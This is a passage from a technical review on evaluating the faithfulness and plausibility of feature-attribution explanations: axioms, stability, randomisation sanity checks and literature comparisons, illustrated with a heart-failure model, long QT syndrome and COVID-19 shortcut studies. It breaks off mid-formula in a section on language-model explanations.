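But a method must satisfy the axioms on all inputs. Consider a patient who has the hospital code and nothing else, with a risk of 0.35. A method that gives the code zero breaks the sensitivity axiom. It also breaks attribution completeness, which requires the attributions to add up to 0.30, unless it attributes the risk to a feature that is the same as in the baseline, such as age over 75 in a younger patient. A hospital can run this check without seeing the model's weights. A single failure shows that a method violates an axiom, but proving that it satisfies one requires working from its formula,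 because testing a few patients doesn't cover all inputs.

Gradients fail the sensitivity axiom because they measure the slope of the output at the input itself, where the output may have levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model with one feature, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises by 1, but the slope at 2 is zero, so the gradient attributes nothing to the feature. Similarly, if a medical model's risk estimate stopped rising once creatinine was very high, the gradient would attribute nothing to creatinine for the sickest patients. Guided backpropagation breaks the axiom for the same reason.

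Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, avoids the problem by using the whole path from the baseline to the input:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (average slope of f for feature i along the straight line from x′ to x)

In the example, the slope is 1 for half the path and 0 for the rest, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full change in the output. The method satisfies attribution completeness for ordinary networks. Completeness matters most when people use the output as a number, such as an insurance premium or a risk of death. It also gives the size and sign of an attribution their meaning, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023).

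Whether an explanation is complete still depends on the baseline. If the researcher uses the average patient from the previous section instead, the baseline risk is 0.59 and complete attributions must add up to 0.95 − 0.59 = 0.36, so X and Y would both fail. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that an explanation is complete unless they know the baseline.

Sundararajan and colleagues also require implementation invariance, which means that two networks with the same output for every input must get the same attributions. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the best method in Samek and colleagues' removal tests, violates this rule, and Sundararajan and colleagues call that a fundamental weakness. Whether it is a weakness depends on the purpose of the explanation. A clinician who asks which inputs mattered doesn't need to see internal differences between the networks, but an engineer who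 asks how a network arrived at its output may want to, since two networks can compute the same output in different ways.

Methods that satisfy the axioms can still disagree. For example, a model might output the smaller of two features, with a baseline of 0 for both and input values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the feature with the value 1, because it is the smaller one along the whole path from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the features could change, and gives each of them half. Both results satisfy completeness, because the credits add up to the change in output, and Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either is somewhat subjective. Mathematicians have since found several sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that each proof fixes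 the class of methods and the path in advance. Satisfying the axioms also doesn't guarantee good results on other tests, and integrated gradients did worse than a random ranking in Hooker and colleagues' retraining experiments.

### Stability under small changes

Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. A clinician would have good reason to distrust an explanation that changed completely when a laboratory result moved by 1%. Yeh and colleagues measure instability with max-sensitivity, which should usually be low. Despite its name, max-sensitivity is unrelated to the sensitivity axiom, which a method should satisfy.

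max-sensitivity = maximum of ‖Φ(f, y) − Φ(f, x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Here x is the input, y is any input within distance r of x, and Φ(f, x) is the list of attributions that the method gives for model f and input x. The double bars stand for a distance, normally the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

Suppose a model uses the exact ejection fraction and creatinine level, and an explanation method gives them attributions of 0.40 and 0.10 for one patient. For three almost identical patients, it gives 0.38 and 0.12, 0.43 and 0.06, and 0.10 and 0.40. The distances from the original attributions are 0.03, 0.05 and 0.42. The max-sensitivity is the largest of these, 0.42, even though two of the three explanations barely changed. Yeh and colleagues estimate the maximum from random samples of nearby inputs, which can miss the worst case, so the true value may be higher than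 the one a study reports.

A method that returned X for every patient would have a max-sensitivity of 0, the best possible score, because its explanation would never change. Y would score worse, and should, because a faithful explanation has to jump wherever the predicted risk jumps. For example, if the laboratory reports creatinine as a number and the model counts it as raised above some cut-off, the predicted risk jumps at the cut-off. A patient just above it gets 0.10 for creatinine and a patient just below gets 0.

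Yeh and colleagues raise both objections themselves. They also prove that if an explanation varies much more than the model's output does, its infidelity must be large for some input nearby. So instability is a bad sign mainly when the output is steady, and a study that reports how much the explanations changed should also report how much the outputs changed.

Their experiments show that stability and faithfulness are only loosely connected. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, smoothing the gradient lowered its max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On CIFAR-10, smoothing lowered the gradient's infidelity but left its max-sensitivity at 1.15. On ImageNet, an explanation designed to minimise infidelity had the lowest infidelity in the comparison, at 0.04, but it was also the least stable, with the highest max-sensitivity, at 1.33.

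Stability has a more practical use in security. Yeh and colleagues cite work by Ghorbani and others, who changed heatmaps significantly by altering images too slightly for people to notice. Random sampling would probably miss such alterations, because an attacker searches for them deliberately. Medical images also vary without an attack, for example because of scanner noise. A later section describes how researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration tested stability on mammograms.

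### Agreement between models and between methods

Some authors call stability "consistency", but the word has other meanings too. Salih and colleagues also use it for how much an explanation differs between models applied to the same data. Velmurugan and colleagues found one classification that uses "consistency", and another that uses "implementation invariance", for the rule that two models with the same training data and predictions should have identical explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues use "consistency" to mean that a method gives the same result when run again. Others use it for agreement between different explanation methods, which Dembinsky and colleagues call mutual coherence. To interpret a consistency score, readers have to check what the researchers varied.

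Agreement between models is a poor test of an explanation method. If age and the hospital code carry nearly the same information, two networks trained on the same records could make nearly the same predictions, one using age and the other using the hospital code. Faithful explanations of the two networks should differ, so a method that credited age in both would show perfect agreement and be wrong about one of them. Comparing explanations across models is more useful to a researcher who wants to learn about the disease, since a high ranking in only one of five equally accurate models is weak evidence for a risk factor.

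Measuring agreement between methods requires only one model. X and Y share one of their two highest-ranked features, which is 50% agreement. Over all four features, their rank correlation is 0.32 on a scale from −1 to 1. Dembinsky and colleagues cite Krishna and colleagues (2022) for evidence that methods can also contradict each other in practice about the same model and input.

An online catalogue of measures from DFKI, the German research centre where Dembinsky and colleagues work, lists 19 publications on this kind of comparison. Some take one method as the reference, most often SHAP, and check how closely another matches it. Others compare several methods and treat agreement as a sign that the explanation is reliable. The catalogue also cites a warning from Kumar and colleagues (2020) that methods may share biases. In the heart-failure example, two methods that both compare a patient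 with the average would both give the hospital code only 0.03, which would mislead a hospital that wants to know whether its model relies on the code.

Methods that disagree can't all be correct if they address the same question, but they may address different ones. Comparing their baselines and assumptions is therefore more sensible than taking a majority vote, which would favour whichever kind of method has the most variants.

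### Correlated predictors

Correlated predictors cause trouble for any ranking, because a model can use one in place of another. Salih and colleagues proposed the normalised movement rate to show how much a ranking depends on such substitutions. It works as follows:

1. Train a model, apply the explanation method and list the predictors from most to least important.
2. Remove the top predictor, train the model again and make a new list.
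3. Count how many places the remaining predictors have moved relative to one another.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with each new list.
5. Scale the total movement so that it lies between 0 and 1.

The cardiac review describes the calculation but gives no formula. One simple way to scale the total movement is to divide it by the largest movement possible. Suppose again that age and the hospital code carry nearly the same information, and that the first list is ejection fraction, hospital code, creatinine, age. Removing the ejection fraction leaves the other three in the same order. Then removing the hospital code makes the new model rely on age, so "creatinine, age" becomes "age, creatinine", a total movement of two places. The largest possible movement was four places in the list of three and two in the list of two, so the rate is 2/6, or 0.33.

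Salih and colleagues interpret a value near 0 as a sign that the predictors are independent or that the method handles correlation well, which makes the explanation more reliable. They consider the explanation unrealistic when the value is near 1. This interpretation treats a change in the model as a fault in the explanation. In the example, the retrained model does rely more on age, and a faithful explanation has to show that. A method that always put the hospital code last, as X does, would rank the predictors in the order ejection fraction, age, creatinine, hospital code. After age was removed, the new model would rely on the code, but the method would still rank it last, so the order would not change and the method would get a perfect score of 0.

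A high rate is better understood as a warning about the data. In that case, clinicians should not read the ranking as a list of separate causes, even if it describes the model accurately.

### Randomising the model

A network's weights hold everything it has learned. If a researcher replaces them with random numbers and the heatmap stays the same, the heatmap cannot depend on what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into the parameter randomisation test:

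1. Make a heatmap of an image with the trained network.
2. Give random weights to the top layer, the one nearest the output, and make the heatmap again.
3. Do the same for the next layer down, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Measure how similar each new heatmap is to the original.

In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the rest intact. For step 4, they used several measures, including the rank correlation between pixels and the structural similarity index, which compares small patches of two images.

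"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested a large network on ImageNet and smaller ones on MNIST and on pictures of clothing. Gradient heatmaps and Grad-CAM maps changed as random values replaced the network's learned weights. Guided backpropagation maps did not change, even when the whole network was random, and neither did guided Grad-CAM maps, which are made by multiplying guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps together.

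The result for integrated gradients depended on how the researchers assessed it. The heatmap for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, still showed the bird's outline after they had randomised several blocks of layers. The rank correlation was also high when they ignored whether attributions were positive or negative. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. The gradient multiplied by the input behaved the same way. Yeh and colleagues later found a similar difference when they randomised only the last layer of a network. For integrated gradients, the correlation was 0.18 with signs and 0.61 without.

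Adebayo and colleagues compare the methods that failed with an edge detector, which marks outlines in an image without using a model. Its output looks much like a guided backpropagation map. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird can easily conclude that the network recognised the bird by its shape, although the outline would appear whatever the network had learned.

Their other test, data randomisation, shuffles the labels of the training images, so the network can learn only by memorising. The researchers trained a network this way until it got more than 95% of the training images right, then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the true labels. The heatmaps from gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM differed substantially between the two networks. Those from guided backpropagation differed somewhat, but still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. Adebayo and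 colleagues argue that if someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random and the explanations stayed the same, those explanations could not have explained how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

Passing the parameter test proves much less than failing it. Suppose the method behind X reads the model's weights but hides the hospital code and divides that feature's importance among the others. Its explanations would change completely if the weights were randomised, so it would easily pass the test despite hiding the code.

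### Objections to the randomisation test

A method can also fail a randomisation test even if it is sensitive to the model. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the images may be responsible. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a trained network should respond to the digit, and a random network may respond to it too. The two heatmaps can then match even if the method describes both networks correctly. ImageNet photographs, which tend to show a single object in the centre, may have the same problem.

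They therefore built tasks in which a trained network should rely on a part of the image that a random one would not. In one, they erased the bottom half of some digits and trained the network to detect which images were damaged. In another, they put two small photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. After training, the network labelled about 77% of these pairs correctly. Guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and its maps highlighted the correct photograph, as did those of the plain gradient.

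These results show that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned. They do not explain why only guided backpropagation failed the original test. The gradient was tested on the same images, so it should have failed too if the images alone caused the failure.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, offer an explanation for the difference. Gradient heatmaps of deep networks look like noise, and two noisy images have little in common. Binder and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the structural similarity between two heatmaps is lowest when the heatmaps are uncorrelated. A method that ignored the model and drew random dots would therefore get one of the best scores in the test. Part of the gradient's good score may come from noise rather than from a close connection with the model.

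They also question whether a good heatmap should change completely when only a network's top layers are randomised, since the lower layers still work as before. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, and a faithful heatmap will leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues randomised everything above the twelfth layer of one network and found that lakes, grass and skin stayed irrelevant in several photographs. Some networks have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer. In one such network, randomising a single layer left the scores for 1,000 classes strongly correlated with the original scores. The network had hardly changed, so its explanations shouldn't have changed much either.

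*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) shows how much the result of a randomisation test can depend on which layers are randomised. It tests a method for explaining the similarity a network computes between two images, here a bee and a fly. When the researchers randomised the network from the top down, the correlation with the original heatmap never rose above 0.28, and they concluded that the method depends on the learned weights. When they randomised the fourth layer alone, the correlation was 0.92, so a study that tested only that layer could have reported a failure.

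Binder and colleagues also ran a removal test in which they replaced patches of an image with blurred ones. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients, although they had done worse under randomisation. This is a strong reason not to rank methods by their randomisation scores. It doesn't prove that these methods are more faithful, because removal tests have the faults described in the previous section, and several of the researchers had helped to invent layer-wise relevance propagation.

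Some of the same researchers tried to repair the test in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024), which proposes two new versions. One averages the heatmaps of many noisy copies of an image before making the comparison, to reduce the advantage of noisy methods. The other randomises the whole network at once and, instead of comparing heatmaps directly, measures how much more complex the heatmap becomes, on the assumption that an explanation of a random network should be less orderly.

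The original test is still useful for its first purpose, exposing methods that ignore the model. Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should use such a method to find faults in a model, but they argue that the test is too easy to help anyone choose among the methods that pass.

### Models with known reasons

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by building a model whose reasons they already know. The heart-failure formula is an example, since anyone can compare X and Y with its weights. For neural networks, researchers usually design the data so that only one part of the input predicts the answer.

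Yeh and colleagues trained two networks on images of birds and frogs, in which one half showed the animal and the other half showed a caption. For the first network, the picture always matched the caption. For the second, they replaced 60% of the pictures with pictures of another class, so only the caption was reliable. Before using the networks, they tested each on the pictures and captions separately to find out which it actually used, rather than which it ought to use. The first was right 90% of the time with the picture alone and 50% with the caption alone, no better than guessing. The second was right 98% of the time with the caption alone and 50% with the picture alone.

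Sixteen people then saw explanations of both networks and said whether each network relied on the picture or the caption.

| Explanation | Infidelity | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
| Gradient with SmoothGrad | 0.38 | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Explanation optimised for low infidelity | 0.00 | 88% |

People who saw the three standard explanations did about as well as guessing, although each network relied almost entirely on one half of the image. The order of the methods supports infidelity as a measure. However, each percentage rests on only 32 answers, so the differences between the three standard methods are not meaningful. The optimised explanation also had an advantage because the researchers built it by removing the left or right half of the image, so it treated each half as a unit.

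Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 362 publications and found that the most common tests compare an explanation with a known answer. They traced versions of these tests to 119 of the publications. Many of the tests use answers that people wrote or drew, so they measure plausibility. A heatmap that always highlights the centre of an image will score well, because photographers usually put objects there. Only 12 publications proposed comparing explanations with a transparent model, where the known answer describes what the model does.

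Designed data also have a weakness, because a method that works on a simple network may fail on a complicated one. A network that chooses between a picture and a caption is much simpler than one that weighs hundreds of laboratory results. Here too, failure is more informative than success, since a method that can't identify whether a network used the picture or the caption is unlikely to detect that another relies on a hospital code.

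### How far the measures can be trusted

A reliable measure should rank explanation methods in roughly the same order on different images. Tomsett and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested whether removal tests do this, using statistics that psychologists developed for questionnaires and raters. They found that the measures could be unreliable and could contradict one another, so a ranking from a small set of images may not hold for another set.

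MetaQuantus, a tool that Hedström and colleagues published in 2023, tests a measure by disturbing the input or the model. A slight disturbance should leave the scores nearly the same, and a severe one should change them. The test can identify measures that are mostly noise or that hardly respond to anything. It can't show that a measure reflects faithfulness, because a measure that passes may still depend on something else, such as how blurry the heatmap is.

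Dembinsky and colleagues found few measures with a threshold for a good score. Their review catalogues the measures but does not test them against one another, which they leave to future research. Until someone makes that comparison, a stability score of 0.3 or a randomisation score of 0.2 has no agreed meaning on its own. They recommend using several measures that work in different ways, repeating each with different reasonable settings, and comparing the results with those of a random explanation. They also consider fidelity the most important property when trust is at stake. This advice would help with X and Y, but only if the researcher tried more than one patient, because X passes the completeness check on the patient with all four features and fails it on the patient who has only the hospital code.

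## Comparing explanations with published knowledge

In the cardiac review by Salih and colleagues, 79 studies compared explanations with published literature, more than the combined number that used experts or proxy measures. This comparison tests plausibility rather than faithfulness, because the literature describes the disease, not the model.

### The usual practice

Researchers train a model, run SHAP or another explanation method, read off the top few features and cite papers that report the same ones. In a review, Salih and colleagues describe a typical example from Gandin and colleagues, whose model predicts heart failure in people with diabetes. Its most relevant features included diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid), years with diabetes, high blood pressure and a score for other illnesses. Gandin and colleagues acknowledged that all of these were well known from earlier work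 on heart failure. Salih and colleagues count this comparison as an evaluation. In their 2023 article on cardiac imaging, they suggest using SHAP and LIME to check whether a model is biologically plausible, and using the results to give people confidence in its outputs.

Such a comparison can mislead even when every citation is accurate. A researcher who wanted support for explanation X could cite *Risk factors for incident heart failure in age‐ and sex‐specific strata*, a large study of English health records that links both age and creatinine to heart failure. But that study is about who develops heart failure, while the model in the example predicts which people who already have it will die.

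Comparing a ranking of features with published knowledge can also miss the direction of an effect. Suppose a model had learned to associate raised creatinine with a lower risk of death, perhaps because its hospital transferred the sickest kidney patients elsewhere before they died. Creatinine might still rank near the top, and a paper that lists it as a risk factor would seem to support the explanation.

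### A stricter procedure

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by doing the literature search first:

1. Write down the question, including the outcome, the kind of patient and the period. For the heart-failure model it is "Which features predict death within a year in people with heart failure?"
2. Choose the databases, the search terms and the rules for including a study before anyone runs the explanation method.
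3. Search for every feature in the model, not just those likely to rank high. Record the studies that support a link, those that contradict it and those that looked for one and found nothing.
4. Use these records to predict each feature's direction and, where the studies allow it, its rank.
5. Run the explanation method and compare its features, directions and ranks with the predictions.
6. Make the same comparison for some random rankings, and report every mismatch.

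Salih and colleagues recommend blinding experts in the same way. Someone who searches the literature without knowing that SHAP ranked diabetes first has no reason to stop at the first supportive paper on diabetes.

Rank is the hardest part to compare because studies measure features in different units and adjust for different variables. Creatinine, for example, may look less important in a study that also includes a diagnosis of kidney disease. Salih and colleagues add that differences in the data, sample size and model all affect an explanation, and want researchers to account for them. A mismatch in rank is therefore weaker evidence than a mismatch in direction.

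Comparing the size of each risk is also useful, because a list of risk factors does not distinguish large risks from small ones. In *A population‐based study of 92 clinically recognized risk factors for heart failure*, one-year mortality ranged from 4.2% for pregnancy-related hormonal disorders to 73.7% for phaeochromocytoma, a rare tumour that usually grows in the adrenal gland. An explanation of a model that predicts one-year mortality could give these two factors equal weight and still match the list perfectly.

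Researchers who work with genes allow for chance with a standard method called pathway enrichment analysis. They look up the top-ranked genes in a curated database that groups genes by biological process, and calculate whether one group appears more often than it would in a random selection. If a model uses 20,000 genes and 200 of them belong to a certain pathway, 100 genes picked at random will include about one from that pathway, so finding eight would be surprising. Using a database also limits researchers' freedom to choose papers that suit them, although it covers well-studied genes better than obscure ones. Software that runs the same literature query for every feature would have a similar advantage and bias, since the number of papers on a feature partly depends on how popular it is to study.

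In the heart-failure example, even the strict procedure would not reveal the flaw in explanation X. The search would find support for the ejection fraction, age and creatinine, and probably nothing about the hospital code, which X says the model does not use. The procedure would find a mismatch only for explanation Y.

### Why almost every explanation matches

Only one of the 79 cardiac studies had explanations that contradicted earlier findings. This may be because the models and explanation methods were good, but it could also have several less reassuring causes.

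Salih and colleagues warn that researchers may cite selectively, choosing the publications that agree with their explanation and partly ignoring the rest. Someone with a list of five features needs only one supportive paper for each, and a large literature often contains one, even for a feature that most studies found unimportant. Their review cannot show how often this happened, because it recorded the comparisons that researchers reported and did not repeat their searches.

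A second cause is the large number of risk factors, which Salih and colleagues also suspect explains the experts' agreement. Besides the 92 recognised factors in the study above, the English records link heart failure to diabetes, an irregular heartbeat, lung disease, social deprivation, smoking, inactivity, body mass index, haemoglobin and the white blood cell count. *Differences in predictors of incident heart failure* adds alcohol intake, waist circumference and cholesterol, and Kusyn, Zdebik and colleagues (2026), in *Well-Known and Novel Behavioural Risk Factors for Heart Failure*, add poor diet, sleep disorders and psychological stress. Many of the columns one would expect in a table of patient data are among these factors.

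Even a random ranking of features can agree with published knowledge if most of the model's features are recognised risk factors. Suppose a model has 40 features and 24 of them are recognised risk factors. A random top five will include at least one recognised factor 99% of the time and at least three 69% of the time. In the four-feature heart-failure model, all of X's top three features are known risk factors and two of Y's are. But a random ranking would do as well as X one time in four, by putting the hospital code last, and no ranking could do worse than Y. When developers choose only features that doctors already consider important, every possible ranking matches, including the reverse of the correct one.

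The single contradiction fits this account, though one case is weak evidence. It came from a study of long QT syndrome, which doctors diagnose from a few specific signs, so an explanation that highlighted other features clearly did not match.

Neither cause can fully explain this, because the other kinds of evaluation hardly ever failed either. According to Salih and colleagues, none of the 27 studies with proxy measures found a contradiction, and most proxy measures don't involve the literature. Researchers may be leaving failed evaluations out of their papers, whatever the method. The review's definitions also make contradictions rare, because an explanation counts as a partial match when only part of it agrees with established knowledge. A list with one familiar feature and several strange ones is therefore not classed as a contradiction.

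### What a match is worth

The value of a match depends on how often unfaithful explanations match too. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an explanation is faithful after a match:

P(faithful after a match) = p × m / [p × m + (1 − p) × u]

Here p is the probability before the comparison, m is the share of faithful explanations that match the literature, and u is the share of unfaithful ones that do. The numbers below are invented. Suppose p is 50%, and 95% of faithful explanations match but so do 85% of unfaithful ones, as might happen for a disease with dozens of risk factors. A match then raises the probability only to 0.475/(0.475 + 0.425), or 53%, so the researcher has learned almost nothing. If only 20% of unfaithful explanations match, the probability rises to 0.475/(0.475 + 0.10), or 83%.

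These calculations assume that the model relies on sound medical features. If it relies on odd features instead, a faithful explanation will show them and will usually fail to match published knowledge. The table shows how this changes the result.

| Situation (invented numbers) | Faithful explanations that match | Unfaithful explanations that match | Probability of faithfulness after a match | After a mismatch |
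|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound model, many known risk factors | 95% | 85% | 53% | 25% |
| Sound model, few known risk factors | 95% | 20% | 83% | 6% |
| One chance in five that the model is unsound, many known risk factors | 78% | 85% | 48% | 59% |
| Unsound model, many known risk factors | 10% | 85% | 11% | 86% |

The 78% in the third row is an average of the 95% for sound models and the 10% for unsound ones, weighted four to one. Even a one-in-five chance that the model is unsound is enough to stop a match from supporting the explanation at all. The heart-failure model is in the last row because it relies on the hospital code, and X matches the literature because it does not show that reliance.

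Citing more papers does little to show that an explanation is faithful to the model. Ten publications that name high blood pressure as a risk factor confirm that it matters in the disease, but an unfaithful explanation that ranks it first would also be consistent with all ten.

Researchers could estimate the match rate for unfaithful explanations by putting fabricated explanations through the same literature search. The closest figures come from Tajgardoon's rating study, in which raters accepted 78% of real features and 52% of fabricated ones. If literature searches separated real from fabricated explanations equally well, a match would raise the probability that an explanation is faithful from 50% to 60%.

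### A contradiction in long QT syndrome

*A deep learning approach identifies new ECG features* (Aufiero, Bleijendaal and colleagues, 2022) is the only study with a contradiction. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. In each beat, a tall spike called the QRS complex appears as the main chambers activate, and a lower bump called the T wave follows as they recover. The QT interval runs from the start of the spike to the end of the T wave. In congenital long QT syndrome, an inherited disorder that can cause sudden death, the heart recovers too slowly, so doctors look for a long QT interval and an abnormal T wave.

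Aufiero and colleagues trained neural networks to distinguish 458 patients with confirmed mutations for congenital long-QT syndrome from 10,000 controls. Heatmaps showed that the QRS complex, especially its first half, was the part of the heartbeat that mattered most. This conflicts with the accepted account of the disease, in which the common mutations disturb the heart's electrical recovery but not its activation, which the QRS complex records. *Polygenic risk modulates myocardial repolarization and T-wave geometry in congenital long-QT syndrome*, from 2026, still describes the syndrome as a disorder of delayed recovery.

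Some evidence supports the result. The networks performed about as well on people whose QT intervals fell in the range that patients and controls share, so they were probably using something besides the length of the interval. They also performed similarly on ECGs from a second hospital, in Leuven. The area under the curve, which is the probability that a model scores a random patient above a random control, was 0.90 in both Amsterdam and Leuven for the first type of the syndrome. For the second type, it was 0.92 in Amsterdam and 0.89 in Leuven. The average spike was also 0.17 to 0.25 millivolts lower in patients than in controls.

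The explanation method is a weak point. Aufiero and colleagues adapted guided Grad-CAM, whose standard version failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test. They could apply their version only to the network's first layer. First layers respond to simple shapes, and the QRS complex is normally the steepest part of the tracing, so the heatmap might highlight it whatever the network had learned. They calculated the heatmap scores from 100 control ECGs that the networks had classified correctly. The scores therefore show what the networks used to recognise healthy people, which may differ from what they used to recognise patients.

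Another concern is that the controls' ECGs all came from people whom the ECG machine's software had labelled normal, while the researchers did not filter the patients' ECGs this way. If the software flags low spikes as abnormal, the filter would have removed controls with low spikes and created a difference unrelated to the mutations. The researchers also had no information on the controls' weight or medical history, although obesity, lung disease and fluid around the heart can lower the spike. The Leuven data could not settle this because the researchers selected those ECGs by the same criteria.

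A surprising result can enter the literature before anyone has resolved such doubts. *Artificial Intelligence in Sports Cardiology*, a 2026 review, says that AI models for long QT syndrome analyse activation patterns as well as the shape of the T wave. A later researcher whose heatmap highlights the QRS complex could cite that sentence, or Aufiero and colleagues, and report that the heatmap agrees with published knowledge, even though that knowledge itself came from explanations of AI outputs.

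### Shortcuts in COVID-19 models

A mismatch can also mean that the model has learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) examines models that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Many such models had learned from positive images from one source and negative images from another, so they could use any difference between the sources to tell positive from negative. DeGrave and colleagues trained models in the same way, using 408 positive images, mainly from scientific publications and websites, and more than 112,000 negative images from one American hospital. The models did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spain.

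The heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, where radiologists look for COVID-19, but they also highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the laterality markers (letters that identify the patient's left or right side). A researcher who published only the lung heatmaps, with citations to radiology papers, could have reported a match. Showing only some heatmaps can mislead readers as much as citing only some papers. If the researcher had reported all the heatmaps, the result would still have counted as a partial match under the cardiac review's definitions.

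Besides using heatmaps, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the laterality markers between a COVID-19-positive and a COVID-19-negative image and compared the effect with that of swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. The new marker multiplied the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million in the negative image and cut them nearly 300-fold in the positive one, far more than random patches usually did. They also moved the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in positive images, and the odds rose about 700-fold. These are single illustrations, but the comparison with random patches makes it unlikely that the effects came merely from damaging the image.

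The researchers also considered other possible causes of the poor performance in Spain. Simpler models showed the same drop, so the network's complexity was not the cause. The drop also remained when the researchers counted only images in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, a check they made because some Spanish patients might have tested positive without any visible signs in their lungs.

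### Telling a discovery from a shortcut

A literature check alone cannot distinguish the QRS complex from the laterality marker, since earlier work describes neither as a sign of the disease. Researchers first need to find out whether the model uses the feature, as the swap test does for the markers. For long QT syndrome, a researcher could lower the QRS complex in a control's ECG, leave the T wave unchanged, and compare the change in output with the effect of equally large changes elsewhere in the beat. If the output hardly changed, the heatmap would be wrong, and there would be no reliance on the QRS complex to explain. Researchers could also check the heatmap by randomising the network's weights.

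A positive result would fit either a discovery or a shortcut, because the model would use the feature in both cases. The next step is to check whether the feature is associated with the disease or with how the data were collected. This is easy for COVID-19, because a laterality marker can't be a symptom. The QRS complex could reflect the disease, so the best test would compare mutation carriers with people who had tested negative for the mutations, using ECGs recorded on the same machines and filtered in the same way. Aufiero and colleagues considered such a control group but chose a much larger one, because few ECGs from mutation-negative people were available. If the difference in the QRS complex disappeared in the comparison with mutation-negative people, it would have come from the selection of controls.

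Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data without using the model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detectors, which are networks built to respond to one suspected shortcut each, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detector can tell positive images from negative ones better than chance, the shortcut is present in the data. The detectors found both shortcuts in COVIDx, an early open collection of COVID-19 X-rays assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three collections assembled by medical professionals. A positive result shows only that a model could use the shortcut, and the method can miss shortcuts for which nobody has built a detector.

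Testing at another hospital is useful but can miss shortcuts that exist in both places. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had passed from front to back or from back to front, just as well in images from new hospitals. If either was correlated with COVID-19 at both hospitals, a model could rely on it and still pass the test. They conclude that genuine signs of the disease accounted for only a minority of their models' performance. The good results in Leuven could also reflect shortcuts shared between hospitals.

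A discovery also has to be confirmed without the model. Once researchers have a specific claim, such as "carriers have a lower QRS complex", they can measure the QRS complex directly in new patients and look for a biological reason. A shortcut usually fails this test, because the feature stops predicting the disease when the data are collected differently.

The model certainly uses the hospital code in explanation Y, but that hospital may take the most severe cases from the whole region, so the code may stand for severity that the other three features do not record. It would then be neither a discovery nor a simple shortcut. The model's estimate could be accurate for the hospital's current patients but become wrong as soon as the hospital changed its admissions policy. The literature would not cover one hospital's admissions, but the hospital's own records would show whether its patients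 arrive sicker.

Salih and colleagues recommend using the literature as additional confirmation alongside other measures, not as a requirement. They argue that requiring agreement would make researchers discard new findings. They are right about mismatches, since a strict rule would have rejected Aufiero and colleagues' result before anyone could test it. It would also have rejected Y and accepted X. However, most matches are weaker evidence than "confirmation" suggests, unless the researcher also shows that a random ranking would have matched less often.

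## Evaluating explanations written by language models

Suppose the hospital replaces its heart-failure formula with a language model and describes the patient with all four features. The model outputs: "The risk of death within a year is about 95%. The heart pumps poorly, the patient is over 75 and the kidneys are working badly." This is explanation X in words. It has no attributions to add up and check against the right total, and it leaves out the hospital code.

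Language models learn from human writing, which is full of explanations, so the reasons they write tend to be fluent whether or not they are faithful. Researchers call a model's explanation of its own answer a self-explanation. Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) notes that heatmaps and similar methods are nearly impossible to use on many of these models, because the models are large and their developers often keep them private. Researchers therefore mostly change the model's input and compare the outputs.

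### Highlighted passages

Before language models wrote their own reasons, the usual explanation for a text model was a set of highlighted words. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark for such explanations. It uses seven collections of texts, including film reviews, Wikipedia passages and reports of clinical trials, in which people marked the passages that support the correct answer. The benchmark measures an explanation's plausibility by its overlap with these passages. A highlighted passage counts as a match if its intersection over union with a marked one, counted in words, is above 0.5.

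Two removal measures test faithfulness:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

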